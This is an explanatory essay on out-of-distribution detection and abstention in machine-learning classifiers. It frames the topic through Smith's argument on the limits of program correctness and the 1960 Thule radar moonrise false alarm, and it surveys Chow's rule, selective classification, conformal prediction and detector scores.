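# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention as answers to the limits of program correctness

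## What was the 1985 objection, and why does it apply to learned systems?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when a machine-learning system has received an input from a different source than the examples it learned from. Abstention means letting the system decline to answer. Engineers often combine the two. For example, a detector flags an unusual X-ray, and the system hands it to a radiologist instead of issuing a diagnosis. Both methods respond to a difficulty that predates modern machine learning. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof can show a program to be correct only relative to a model of the world, the partial picture of reality that people use to specify and build the program. The proof does not test that model. A system that learns from examples depends on those examples in a similar way. A detector also depends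 on its own model of what counts as familiar, so it remains open whether detection and abstention answer Smith's objection or only shift it to the detector's model.

### The moonrise at Thule

Smith, who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and at Stanford, wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He began with a false alarm of 5 October 1960. The first station of the United States' Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a group of powerful radars at Thule in Greenland, had started work five days earlier, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified history from the Institute for Defense Analyses. When the moon rose, the radar pulses bounced off it, and a warning of missile attack reached NORAD, the command in charge of North American air defense.

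The fullest official account is *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, by the Air Defense Command, which later took over the Thule station. The radars scanned the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. An object crossed the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. The display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. But the system also calculated where incoming missiles would land, and this time it produced no impact predictions, so the staff treated the alarm as false.

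Accounts of the incident differ on how certain the system was of an attack and how alarmed people were. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the system's certainty at 99.9 percent, but neither official history gives a percentage in its account, so the figure should probably be left out. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent and bombers waiting on the runways, while the official histories describe NORAD dismissing the alarm without much trouble. The histories are the better sources, though an air command had little reason to dwell on panic when writing about itself.

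The technical cause is clearer. A pulsed radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo. An object 3,000 miles away, roughly the limit of the system's range, returns an echo in three or four hundredths of a second. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, and the radar had sent many more pulses by then. An echo that late can look like the prompt echo of a more recent pulse. According to Time, the moon's reflections looked just like those of much nearer missiles on the screens.

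Existing physics was enough to foresee this. Six months later, *BMD Assessment* (1961), from the Pentagon's research directorate (DDRE), remarked that a radar echo from the moon had been a notable feat only a few years earlier and that such echoes had since become numerous and powerful. The warning system's development radar was itself used for pioneering lunar experiments, as Stone and Banner (2000) recount in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites and Planets*. People in the field knew that radar could reach the moon, but the designers did not consider the moon as a possible source of echoes at Thule.

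Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. According to ADC, test equipment inside the station and vehicles driving near the radar reflectors then set off more false alarms. Satellites and their fragments later did the same, which required another modification in July 1961. Each repair dealt with a source of error that had already caused an alarm.

### What a proof of correctness proves

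Program verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs do what they should. In 1985, Smith estimated that its methods could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, while the planned Star Wars missile defense would need ten million or more. His main objection applies to programs of any size, even a short one with a flawless proof.

The argument starts from how people build software. Before writing a program that sets drug doses, an engineer decides which facts matter, such as the patient's weight, the drug and the rate of absorption, and ignores others, such as the patient's taste in music. In Smith's example, traffic lights rely on a model in which traffic consists of objects containing a lot of metal, because the detectors under the road respond to metal. Bicycles contain too little iron, so cyclists get stuck at red lights. Smith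 did not blame anyone for leaving things out, because a model that included everything would be too complicated to use. But programs act on real patients and real traffic, in a world where everything the model left out is still present.

Programmers then write two texts based on the model. The specification states what should happen, for instance that a truck should deliver milk once to every store by the shortest total route. The program states how to do it, for instance by driving four blocks north, turning right, and stopping at the grocery. A proof of correctness shows that any system following the program will satisfy the specification. Since both texts are written in terms of the same model, the proof only compares two descriptions. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness" altogether.

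A program with a sound proof of correctness can therefore still fail in two ways. Smith showed one of them with a program that factors numbers. Its specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, and it will return 1 and C for every other number too. The proof is still valid, because the programmer forgot to specify that neither A nor B may equal 1. If the programmer adds that condition, a new version could return −1 and −14 and still meet the specification. Because the example involves only arithmetic, the failure comes entirely from the difference between what the programmer specified and what the programmer wanted.

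The moonrise was the other kind of failure, in which the model itself leaves out something in the world that matters. A better specification in the same terms would not have helped. Smith saw no reason to think the designers would have discovered the problem with the moon by writing a formal specification for Thule and proving the software against it.

Smith used the example of a refrigerator to argue that more careful design would not have been enough. A contract for one might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a certain volume and a maximum power consumption. It would probably not say that the door must not fire projectiles, or what happens to the temperature guarantee if the owner puts a running toaster inside. People who read contracts use common sense to fill such gaps, but a program has only what somebody put into it, and the list of things to put in has no natural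 end.

Logicians have a precise discipline called model theory, but it studies how descriptions relate to models. Smith wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world, and little agreement on what one would look like. Simulation doesn't test that relation, because whoever writes a simulated missile attack bases it on some model of missile attacks. A program that performs well in the simulation has been shown to work only under that model. Testing the model against the world requires using the program in the real setting. When a robot arm misses the wheel it reaches for, for example, its builders get some evidence about their model. Smith hoped that nobody would ever run that test on a missile defense.

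### What defenders of verification can say

Smith conceded that proofs of this kind are very useful, because attempting one forces people to set out their model explicitly and completely. Many simple bugs come from vagueness about the model, and programmers often find them while working on a proof, even though the finished proof does not identify them.

Hähnle defends verification in *Program and Code* by distinguishing the program, a mathematical object with an exact meaning, from the code, the artifact that produces signals on a physical machine. People often confuse the two. He uses the distinction to reject a well-known claim that verification is impossible. On this view, a theorem about a program is as secure as any other theorem, and the fact that it doesn't cover radar hardware or the moon is not a defect.

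This is a fair defense of the word "proof", but it does little to weaken Smith's argument, because he had already singled out mathematics as the field whose subject matter consists of models. It also doesn't resolve the problem at Thule, where somebody still had to connect the mathematical object to an antenna. Others in the debate ended up close to Smith. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) discussed the moonrise and agreed that such failures deserve concern, citing a compendium of computer failures, some so subtle that only experience revealed them. The blogger egdaylight discusses Smith's paper alongside a column by the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who held that formal verification can show only the consistency of two formal models, and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Much of the disagreement is about what "correct"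 should mean.

The defenders have a better argument, which is that once people have written an assumption down, they can check it while the system runs. If the Thule specification had said "every echo comes from an object within 3,000 miles," it would have been wrong, but an engineer who read it could have built a test for late echoes. Out-of-distribution detectors attempt a similar check for systems whose assumptions nobody wrote down.

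### From programs to classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse" for a photograph. To build a learned classifier, engineers collect examples labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match most of the labels. No programmer writes the rule. The classifier's output depends on properties of the input called features. In older systems, people chose the features by hand, such as body weight or the amount of metal above a road sensor. A modern network computes its own features from the raw pixels in a series of layers.

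The last layer produces one number per class, which engineers call a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive shares that add up to 1. For logits z₁ to z_K, the share of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse into shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest share, here 93.6 percent for "cat", is the softmax confidence, and people often read it as the probability that the answer is right. That reading is wrong for a photograph of a truck, because the shares must still add up to 1 over cat, dog and horse. The formula also depends only on the differences between logits, so −6, −9 and −10 produce the same shares as 4, 1 and 0. A high confidence means that one class scored much higher than the others on the list, which can happen even when that class doesn't fit the input at all.

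Statisticians treat training examples as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different one. In a learned classifier, the examples, the list of labels and the features together take the place of the model of the world in Smith's argument. Each can leave something out. The label list may lack trucks, the examples may show horses only in daylight, and the features may discard what matters, as the metal detectors do with bicycles.

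This last kind of omission is especially hard to fix by adding a detector afterwards. A road sensor gives nearly the same reading for a bicycle as for an empty road, so no procedure using that reading alone can detect that something unusual has arrived. The moonrise may have been an easier case. In his memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule, says that the speeds, angles and frequency shifts of the moon's echoes did not fit the system's model of a real threat, but that the volume of returns overwhelmed the computers. McManus is not reliable on every point (he has the warnings going to Cheyenne Mountain, whereas ADC places the command center at Ent Air Force Base). If he is right about the echoes, the data contained evidence that the input was unfamiliar, but the system did not make good use of it.

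The usual check on a learned classifier resembles Smith's simulations. Engineers train the network on some of the examples and measure its error rate on the rest. Because both parts come from one source, a good result shows that the network agrees with that source but gives no assurance about photographs from anywhere else.

The comparison with Smith's programs is imperfect because nobody wrote down the classifier's model. A traffic engineer can look up why the lights ignore bicycles, but no document lists a trained network's assumptions. Smith granted that verification makes people spell out their model, but ordinary training doesn't require them to do so. People did draw up the label list and decide where to collect the photographs, so the label list comes closest to what Smith had in mind.

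The classifier has an advantage over the program in another respect, because its examples are records of the world and statistics can link them to future use. Suppose a classifier gets 5 percent of 10,000 randomly chosen test images wrong. Its true error rate on the source of those images is then very probably between 4.6 and 5.4 percent, and a larger test would narrow the range. Smith said that no theory covered the step from model to world, but statistics provides part of one. The guarantee holds in actual use, however, only if the inputs come from the same source as the test images. That is an assumption about the world, and no number of test images from the old source can establish it. Smith's objection to programs applied to everything the model left out, whereas for learned classifiers it applies mostly to this one assumption.

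### Three kinds of shift

The assumption can fail in several ways, and whether a detector can catch the failure depends on which one occurs. Here p(x) is the probability of meeting an input x, and p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer to x.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a clinic trains a classifier on photographs of skin lesions from one camera, then buys another that renders colors differently. The images change, but the diagnosis for each lesion stays the same. Many classifiers handle mild changes of this sort, so an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong answer.

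Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the known classes, like the truck among the cats, dogs and horses. Any known class would be a wrong answer, so this is the clearest case for abstention.

Under conditional shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) stays the same while the correct answers for those inputs, p(y | x), change. For example, if a medical association lowers the blood-pressure threshold for hypertension, some patients who used to count as healthy will count as ill with the same readings. A classifier trained before the change will mislabel them, and inspecting the inputs cannot reveal the error.

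Whether an event is a semantic shift or a covariate shift can depend on the choice of labels. If the labels at Thule are "missile" and "satellite", the moon is a semantic shift because it is neither. If they are "attack" and "no attack", the moon is a covariate shift because its echoes are an unfamiliar kind of "no attack".

### Three questions for any response

Every safeguard, including the repair at Thule, assumes something about inputs it has not seen. According to McManus, engineers fitted a device that shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half, so that when the slow echo from the moon returned, the receiver was tuned to a different frequency. Operators switched the device on when the almanac forecast a moonrise. This worked for a very late echo at a predictable time, but it did not help with satellites, whose echoes came from much nearer.

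Some errors that would show the assumption is false are much harder to notice than others. At Thule, a false alarm appeared at once on a display that people were watching. But McManus notes that the device left the receivers somewhat out of tune, and if that had made them unable to pick up a faint missile, nothing in ordinary operation would have shown it. The same imbalance arises wherever a safeguard sends flagged inputs to a person and lets the others through, because people seldom examine the inputs that weren't flagged.

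The consequences of a false assumption often fall on someone other than the person who made it. The engineers who put metal detectors under the road got a cheap sensor that works for nearly all traffic, but a cyclist it fails to detect is left waiting at a red light.

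## How does a classifier decide when to abstain, and what does that guarantee?

The simplest way to make a classifier abstain is to set a threshold on its confidence. The classifier answers when its confidence is above the threshold and passes the case to a person when it is below. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out the best possible rule in 1957 and developed it further in 1970.

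### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. In the X-ray example, c would be the price of the radiologist's time as a fraction of the harm done by a wrong diagnosis. For a given input, let p be the probability that the most probable class is the right one. Naming that class costs 1 − p on average, because the answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. No other class would be cheaper to name. Abstaining costs c whatever the input. Answering is therefore the better choice when 1 − p is no larger than c, or in other words when

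p ≥ 1 − c.

If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when the probability p of its top class is at least 90 percent. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual inputs, so a rule that picks the option with the lower expected penalty for each input also has the lowest expected total. With three classes, the top class always has a probability of at least one third, so the expected penalty for guessing is at most two thirds of the penalty for an error. If the penalty for abstaining is higher than that, the rule never abstains.

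The derivation of Chow's rule uses the true probabilities, but a classifier has only estimates. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and c = 0.1 for abstaining. Given the photograph with a softmax confidence of 93.6 percent for "cat", the classifier answers, because its estimated chance of error, 6.4 percent, is below c. But if only 70 percent of photographs with that score really show cats, answering has an average loss of 0.3, three times the loss from abstaining. If the photograph shows a truck and the classifier has no class for trucks, every answer is wrong and the loss is 1. Underconfidence also increases the loss. A network that reports 85 percent confidence on inputs it gets right 98 percent of the time will abstain on them, for a loss of 0.1 each, when answering would have an average loss of 0.02. Chow's rule is therefore optimal only relative to the estimated probabilities,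 much as Smith thought a program could be correct only relative to a model, because no step of the derivation compares the probabilities with the world.

### Trading coverage for risk

The rule also needs a value for c, which can be hard to find. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave the example of setting the costs for an autopilot that hands the car back to its driver. They preferred an approach in which the user specifies only a tolerable error rate.

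A selective classifier consists of a classifier and a rule that says which inputs it will answer. Two numbers describe its performance. Coverage is the share of all inputs that it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it answers:

selective risk = (share of inputs answered wrongly) / (share of inputs answered).

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk as well. Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs, and its answers are ranked from most to least confident. The fifth, ninth and tenth are wrong. If the classifier answers all ten, its risk is 30 percent. If it answers only the top eight, one is wrong and the risk is 12.5 percent. If it answers only the top four, the risk is zero. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows what share of inputs the classifier must leave unanswered to reach a given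 error rate.

Risk doesn't always fall as coverage shrinks. Answering only the five highest-confidence photographs gives a risk of 20 percent, which is higher than the risk from answering eight, because the classifier gets the fifth one wrong despite its high confidence.

Confidence scores used to decide when to abstain only have to rank right answers above wrong ones, so softmax confidence may work even where its percentages are misleading. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with a more elaborate score called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and measures how much the output varies. Softmax did better on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At 60 percent coverage, its selective risk was about 10 percent, against more than 20 percent for dropout.

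### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A curve drawn from a limited number of examples may look better than the true curve by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore designed an algorithm that accounts for this when choosing a threshold. It needs calibration data, which are labeled examples not used to train the network.

The algorithm sorts the calibration examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the examples the classifier would answer, n, and the wrong answers among them, e. Then it computes an upper bound b on the true selective risk. The bound is the error rate at which n answers would contain e or fewer errors with only a very small probability:

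P(at most e errors in n answers, if the true error rate is b) = δ / k.

δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts, and k is the number of thresholds the algorithm will try. If b is below the target, the classifier can answer more often, so the algorithm tries a lower threshold. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so 25,000 examples need 15 steps. The algorithm must divide δ by k because each extra threshold adds another chance that the sample makes the error rate look lower than it is.

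The allowance for luck can be large. If 16 of 800 answers are wrong, the observed risk is 2 percent, but the bound for a single threshold with δ = 0.001 is about 4 percent. Someone who wants to guarantee 2 percent must find a threshold with clearly fewer errors or collect more calibration data.

On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 images for calibration and a similar number for testing, with δ = 0.001. The results for ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, show how much each target reduced coverage.

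| Target for selective risk | Coverage on test images | Selective risk on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 24.5% |

In an easier version of the task, an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's top five. The same network could then guarantee an error rate of at most 2 percent while answering about 59 percent of the images. Networks have improved a lot since 2017, so these coverage figures are out of date, but the statistical argument does not depend on the network.

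With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound. This guarantee applies to the average over all answered inputs and may hide large differences between groups. If 80 of the 800 answers concern one group of patients and 8 of those are wrong, the risk for that group is 10 percent. The other 720 answers contain the remaining 8 errors, so their risk is 1.1 percent, and the overall risk is still 2 percent.

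The guarantee, like any error rate measured on test images, applies to future inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. The ImageNet test met this condition because its calibration and test images were two halves of one collection.

### Conformal prediction sets

A classifier can output a set of possible classes instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, guarantees that this set contains the right class with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

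In a simple version, an engineer takes 99 labeled photographs and gives each a misfit score, which is 1 minus the softmax share of its correct class. The engineer takes the 90th smallest score as the cutoff, say 0.8. For a new photograph, the set includes every class whose misfit score is at most 0.8, meaning a share of at least 0.2. Shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 for cat, dog and horse produce the set {cat}. Shares of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 produce {cat, dog}.

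The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Suppose the new photograph is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 photographs is equally likely. Then the misfit score of its correct class is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of falling within the cutoff, in which case the set includes the correct class. This holds even if the softmax shares are inaccurate, although a poor network produces larger sets.

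Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution, but it excludes the same problem cases. Patients from one hospital are generally not exchangeable with patients from another, and if a classifier with no truck class is given an image of a truck, its prediction set cannot include the correct class.

A system could use these sets to abstain, answering only when the set contains a single class. But the 90 percent guarantee applies to all the sets together, so the single-class answers can be wrong more than 10 percent of the time. Suppose 60 of 100 inputs get a single class and 8 of those are wrong, while the 40 larger sets miss the right class only twice. The sets contain the right class 90 times in 100, as guaranteed, but about 13 percent of the single-class answers are wrong.

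To limit the error rate among the answered inputs, researchers use an extension called conformal risk control. The original method assumes that moving the threshold in the cautious direction never increases the quantity it controls. Selective classification breaks that assumption. In the ten-photograph example, answering five was riskier than answering eight. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such cases by adding a correction for stability. The correction is small if removing any one calibration example would barely move the chosen threshold, and it is usually small when the confidence ranking is sensible.

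Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration examples and a target accuracy of 90 percent. The estimated correction was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below the target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. A method with a high-probability guarantee, like that of Geifman and El-Yaniv, was more conservative and classified fewer images. This is because conformal risk control limits the average risk over many possible calibration sets, so accuracy may still fall below the target for a particular set. Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the calibration data, and he left a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work.

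### The same threshold at a new site

Suppose a hospital sets a threshold with one of these methods. Of 1,000 inputs, the classifier answers 800 and gets 16 wrong, so coverage is 80 percent and selective risk is 2 percent. A second hospital installs the same classifier with the same threshold. There the classifier also answers 800 of 1,000 inputs, but it gets 120 wrong, so selective risk is 15 percent.

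Coverage is the same at both hospitals, so it can't be used to detect the errors. Average confidence could be the same too, because both numbers depend only on the scores, and a score can stay high even when it no longer corresponds to correct answers. The errors become visible only when someone finds out the correct diagnoses. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee doesn't apply to the second hospital's patients, who never met its condition. Similarly, the factoring program's proof remained valid while the program returned 1 and 14.

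If we weigh abstentions against errors as Chow does, and count each abstention as a tenth of an error, the first hospital's 16 errors and 200 abstentions add up to 36. Sending all 1,000 cases to a doctor would count as 100, so the classifier is well worth using there. The second hospital's 120 errors and 200 abstentions add up to 140, so it would do better to switch the classifier off.

Not every shift is so quiet. If the new images had lowered the network's confidence, coverage might have dropped to 50 percent, and somebody would probably have asked why. The classifier might even have kept its risk low by handing over the unfamiliar cases. Whether abstention protects a system under shift therefore depends on whether the confidence scores fall for the inputs it gets wrong, which is a matter for experiment. (Guarantees for arbitrary new inputs require other methods, and recalibrating at the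 new site requires labels from it.)

### How far real classifiers fall short

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how close selective classifiers come to the best possible ordering. A classifier that is right on 70 percent of inputs could ideally answer all of those first, with no errors up to 70 percent coverage. Beyond that, it has to accept wrong answers. If a is its accuracy on all inputs, the ideal accuracy among the answered inputs is

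1 for coverage up to a, and a / coverage beyond that.

The selective classification gap is the distance between this ideal curve and the real one. In the example of the ten photographs, the gap at 70 percent coverage is one seventh, because one of the top seven answers is wrong and ideally none would be. Averaging the gap over all levels of coverage gives a single number that is zero for a perfect ordering.

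Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even a perfect classifier would sometimes be wrong. The network may be too simple for the task. The confidence scores may rank the answers badly. A small test sample adds random error. The fifth source is practical problems, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift. These sources overlap. A larger network, for example, often improves both the answers and their ranking, so Rabanser and Papernot cannot always attribute a share of the gap to one source.

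To test the effect of shift, the study used CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs in ten classes, altered with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artifacts at five levels of severity. As severity rose, the classifier fell further below its ideal curve. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, reports an average gap of 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 at the highest severity. The study also used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The gap also widened under this naturally occurring shift.

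Part of this increase comes from the lower accuracy itself, because a classifier that makes more errors has more of them to misrank. A classifier that chose at random which inputs to answer would have an average gap of about 0.05 at 95 percent accuracy and 0.31 at 60 percent, so the gap doesn't measure ranking alone. But Rabanser and Papernot conclude from the curves that under strong shift, abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs and selective classifiers become confidently wrong.

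The second hospital might be able to repair its system by raising the threshold if right answers there still tend to score higher than wrong ones. The gap covers every threshold, so when it is wide because the scores no longer reliably rank right answers above wrong ones, a new threshold will help much less.

### Which remedies helped

The most common remedy for misleading confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing the logits 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 93.6 to 73.6 percent. Engineers choose the divisor so that the reported confidence matches the actual accuracy on calibration data as closely as possible. This can help with Chow's rule, which depends on accurate percentages, but it does little for the gap. Scaling lowers all the confidences together and rarely changes the order of inputs by confidence,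 so at a given coverage the classifier answers almost exactly the same inputs as before.

Rabanser and Papernot compared four methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The thesis reports the average gap and the calibration error, which measures how far the reported confidence is from the actual accuracy. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Small network: gap | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error |
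|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but left its gap nearly unchanged. The ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks that started training from different random values, helped most. Where the networks disagree, the averaged confidence falls, so an input that one network confidently gets wrong can move down the ranking. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, brought a smaller improvement.

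The table also shows that replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap more than any change of method did. This fits an earlier result. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) examined networks with special components for abstaining and attributed their success to better classification in general. It recommends using the classifier's own scores to decide when to answer.

Rabanser changed his position on two other ways of adjusting scores: some forms of binning, which groups similar scores together, and vector scaling, which adjusts the logits class by class. His thesis lists both among the methods that could improve the ranking, but in his paper with Papernot he advises against using them for selective classification, citing evidence that they make the ranking worse.

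All of these comparisons used data without a shift. For shifted data, Rabanser and Papernot suggest giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, adapting the network to the new site, or running statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones. They did not test whether any of these closes the gap on CIFAR-10C or Camelyon17. They conclude that a selective classifier in real use needs either a ranking that stays reliable under the shift or a separate safeguard that detects the shift.

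## How do detectors score an input as unfamiliar?

A separate safeguard against shift is usually a detector that runs alongside the classifier and gives every input a familiarity score. The system flags any input that scores below a threshold. Engineers usually choose the threshold so that 95 percent of in-distribution examples pass. They need no unfamiliar examples to do this, but it fixes the rate of false alarms at about 50 in every 1,000 ordinary images.

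Researchers report two numbers for a detector. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that still pass as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of in-distribution inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent. Suppose four familiar photographs score 9, 8, 6 and 4, and three unfamiliar ones score 7, 3 and 2. The familiar photograph scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 83 percent.

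The usual test design goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). They trained a network on one dataset, then used that dataset's test images as familiar inputs and took unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. For a network that read handwritten digits, the unfamiliar inputs were letters, photographs and random noise.

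### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum softmax probability, also called softmax confidence. By this score, an input is familiar if one class is clearly more probable than the others. The percentages were misleading, since the digit network's confidence averaged 91 percent on random noise. But its confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so the AUROC was 90 percent. The score did much worse when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs were similar. For a network that labeled parts of speech in newspaper articles, the AUROC for separating newspaper words from blog words was only 61 percent.

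Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also uses the overall level of the logits. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly that logit with its sign reversed. An input therefore has low energy, and counts as familiar, if at least one class has a high logit, whatever the other logits are.

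Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives one photograph the logits (6, 1) and another the logits (1, −4). The logits differ by 5 in both cases, so both photographs have a softmax confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−5)) = 0.993. Their energies are about −6.0 and −1.0. If the energy detector's threshold is −3, chosen because 95 percent of familiar photographs have a lower energy, it flags only the second photograph, while a softmax detector scores both the same. Logits of (6, 6), perhaps from a photograph of a cat and a dog together, give a confidence of only 0.5 but an energy of −6.7, so a softmax detector would flag a photograph that the energy detector accepts.

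Liu and colleagues found the first kind of disagreement in real images. Their network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its softmax confidence was 1.0 for one of those photographs and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Replacing softmax confidence with energy lowered the average FPR95 over six outside datasets from 51 to 33 percent. On photographs of textures, however, AUROC was three points lower with energy than with softmax confidence.

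"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" explains the improvement by arguing that training lowers the energy of the training examples. This argument is incomplete because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit would lower every energy by 5 without changing the loss. The evidence for using energy is therefore mainly experimental.

An ensemble provides another signal, because a detector can measure how much the answers of its networks differ. A common formula uses the entropy H, which is highest when the shares are equal:

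H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

disagreement = H(the networks' average shares) − the average of H over the networks.

If two networks both assign a photograph 50 percent "cat" and 50 percent "dog", their disagreement is zero. If one assigns 99 percent to "cat" and the other assigns 99 percent to "dog", the average is still 50 percent each, but the disagreement is about 0.64. The first photograph may be ambiguous. In the second case, the training examples did not determine which rule is right, and researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. An input is familiar by this score if the training examples were enough to make the networks agree.

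### Distances from the training examples

Other detectors use the features that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis method finds the mean feature vector μ_c of the training examples in each class c. It also estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within classes and which ones vary together. If f(x) is the feature vector of an input, its squared distance from class c is

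d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and its familiarity score is the smallest of these distances with the sign reversed. The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in a direction where the training examples hardly vary. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that differs from the class mean by 0.5 in the first has a squared distance of 0.25, but a difference of 0.5 in the second gives 25. A familiar input is one that lies close to the center of a known class by this measure.

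The center can be a poor summary of a class. If the training photographs show horses either from the side or from the front, the mean may fall between the two groups, where there are no photographs. The nearest-neighbor method avoids this by storing the feature vectors of the training examples and measuring the distance from the input to the k-th closest one. An input counts as familiar if it has enough training examples nearby. The drawback is that the system has to store and search all these vectors.

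OpenMax comes from research on open-set recognition, where a classifier must reject classes it has never seen. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced softmax with a version that has an extra class, "unknown". For each known class, they averaged the logits of the training examples that the network got right and measured how far each example was from that average. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. From this curve, the method estimates the probability w that a new input at a given distance is an outlier for the class. It moves that share of the class's logit to "unknown". Leaving out a correction for the rank of the class, the new logits are

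z_k (1 − w_k) for class k, and w_1 z_1 + … + w_K z_K for "unknown".

OpenMax treats an input as familiar if its whole pattern of logits resembles that of correctly classified examples. It can therefore reject the photograph with logits of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", which softmax and energy both treat as familiar. If the photograph's pattern is so unusual for a cat that w is 0.8 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the logits become 1.2 and 1, with 4.8 for "unknown", and softmax gives "unknown" 95 percent. In a test with 80,000 images, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than a threshold on softmax confidence did. Bendale and Boult noted that it was unlikely to reject close variants of a known class, such as another kind of shark.

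Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither family of scores measures whether an input came from another source. Scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which label to assign, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual. Either kind of score can therefore be wrong about the input's source, however well engineers tune the formula.

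Two recent papers reran the older scores. *CORE* (2026) used CIFAR-100 and averaged over eight outside datasets. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) used ImageNet with three outside datasets that differ strongly from it.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: AUROC | ImageNet, ResNet-50: AUROC | ImageNet, ResNet-50: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.2% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
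| Energy | 80.3% | 89.5% | 38.4% |
| Nearest neighbor | 81.5% | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3% | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| OpenMax | – | 89.3% | 34.3% |

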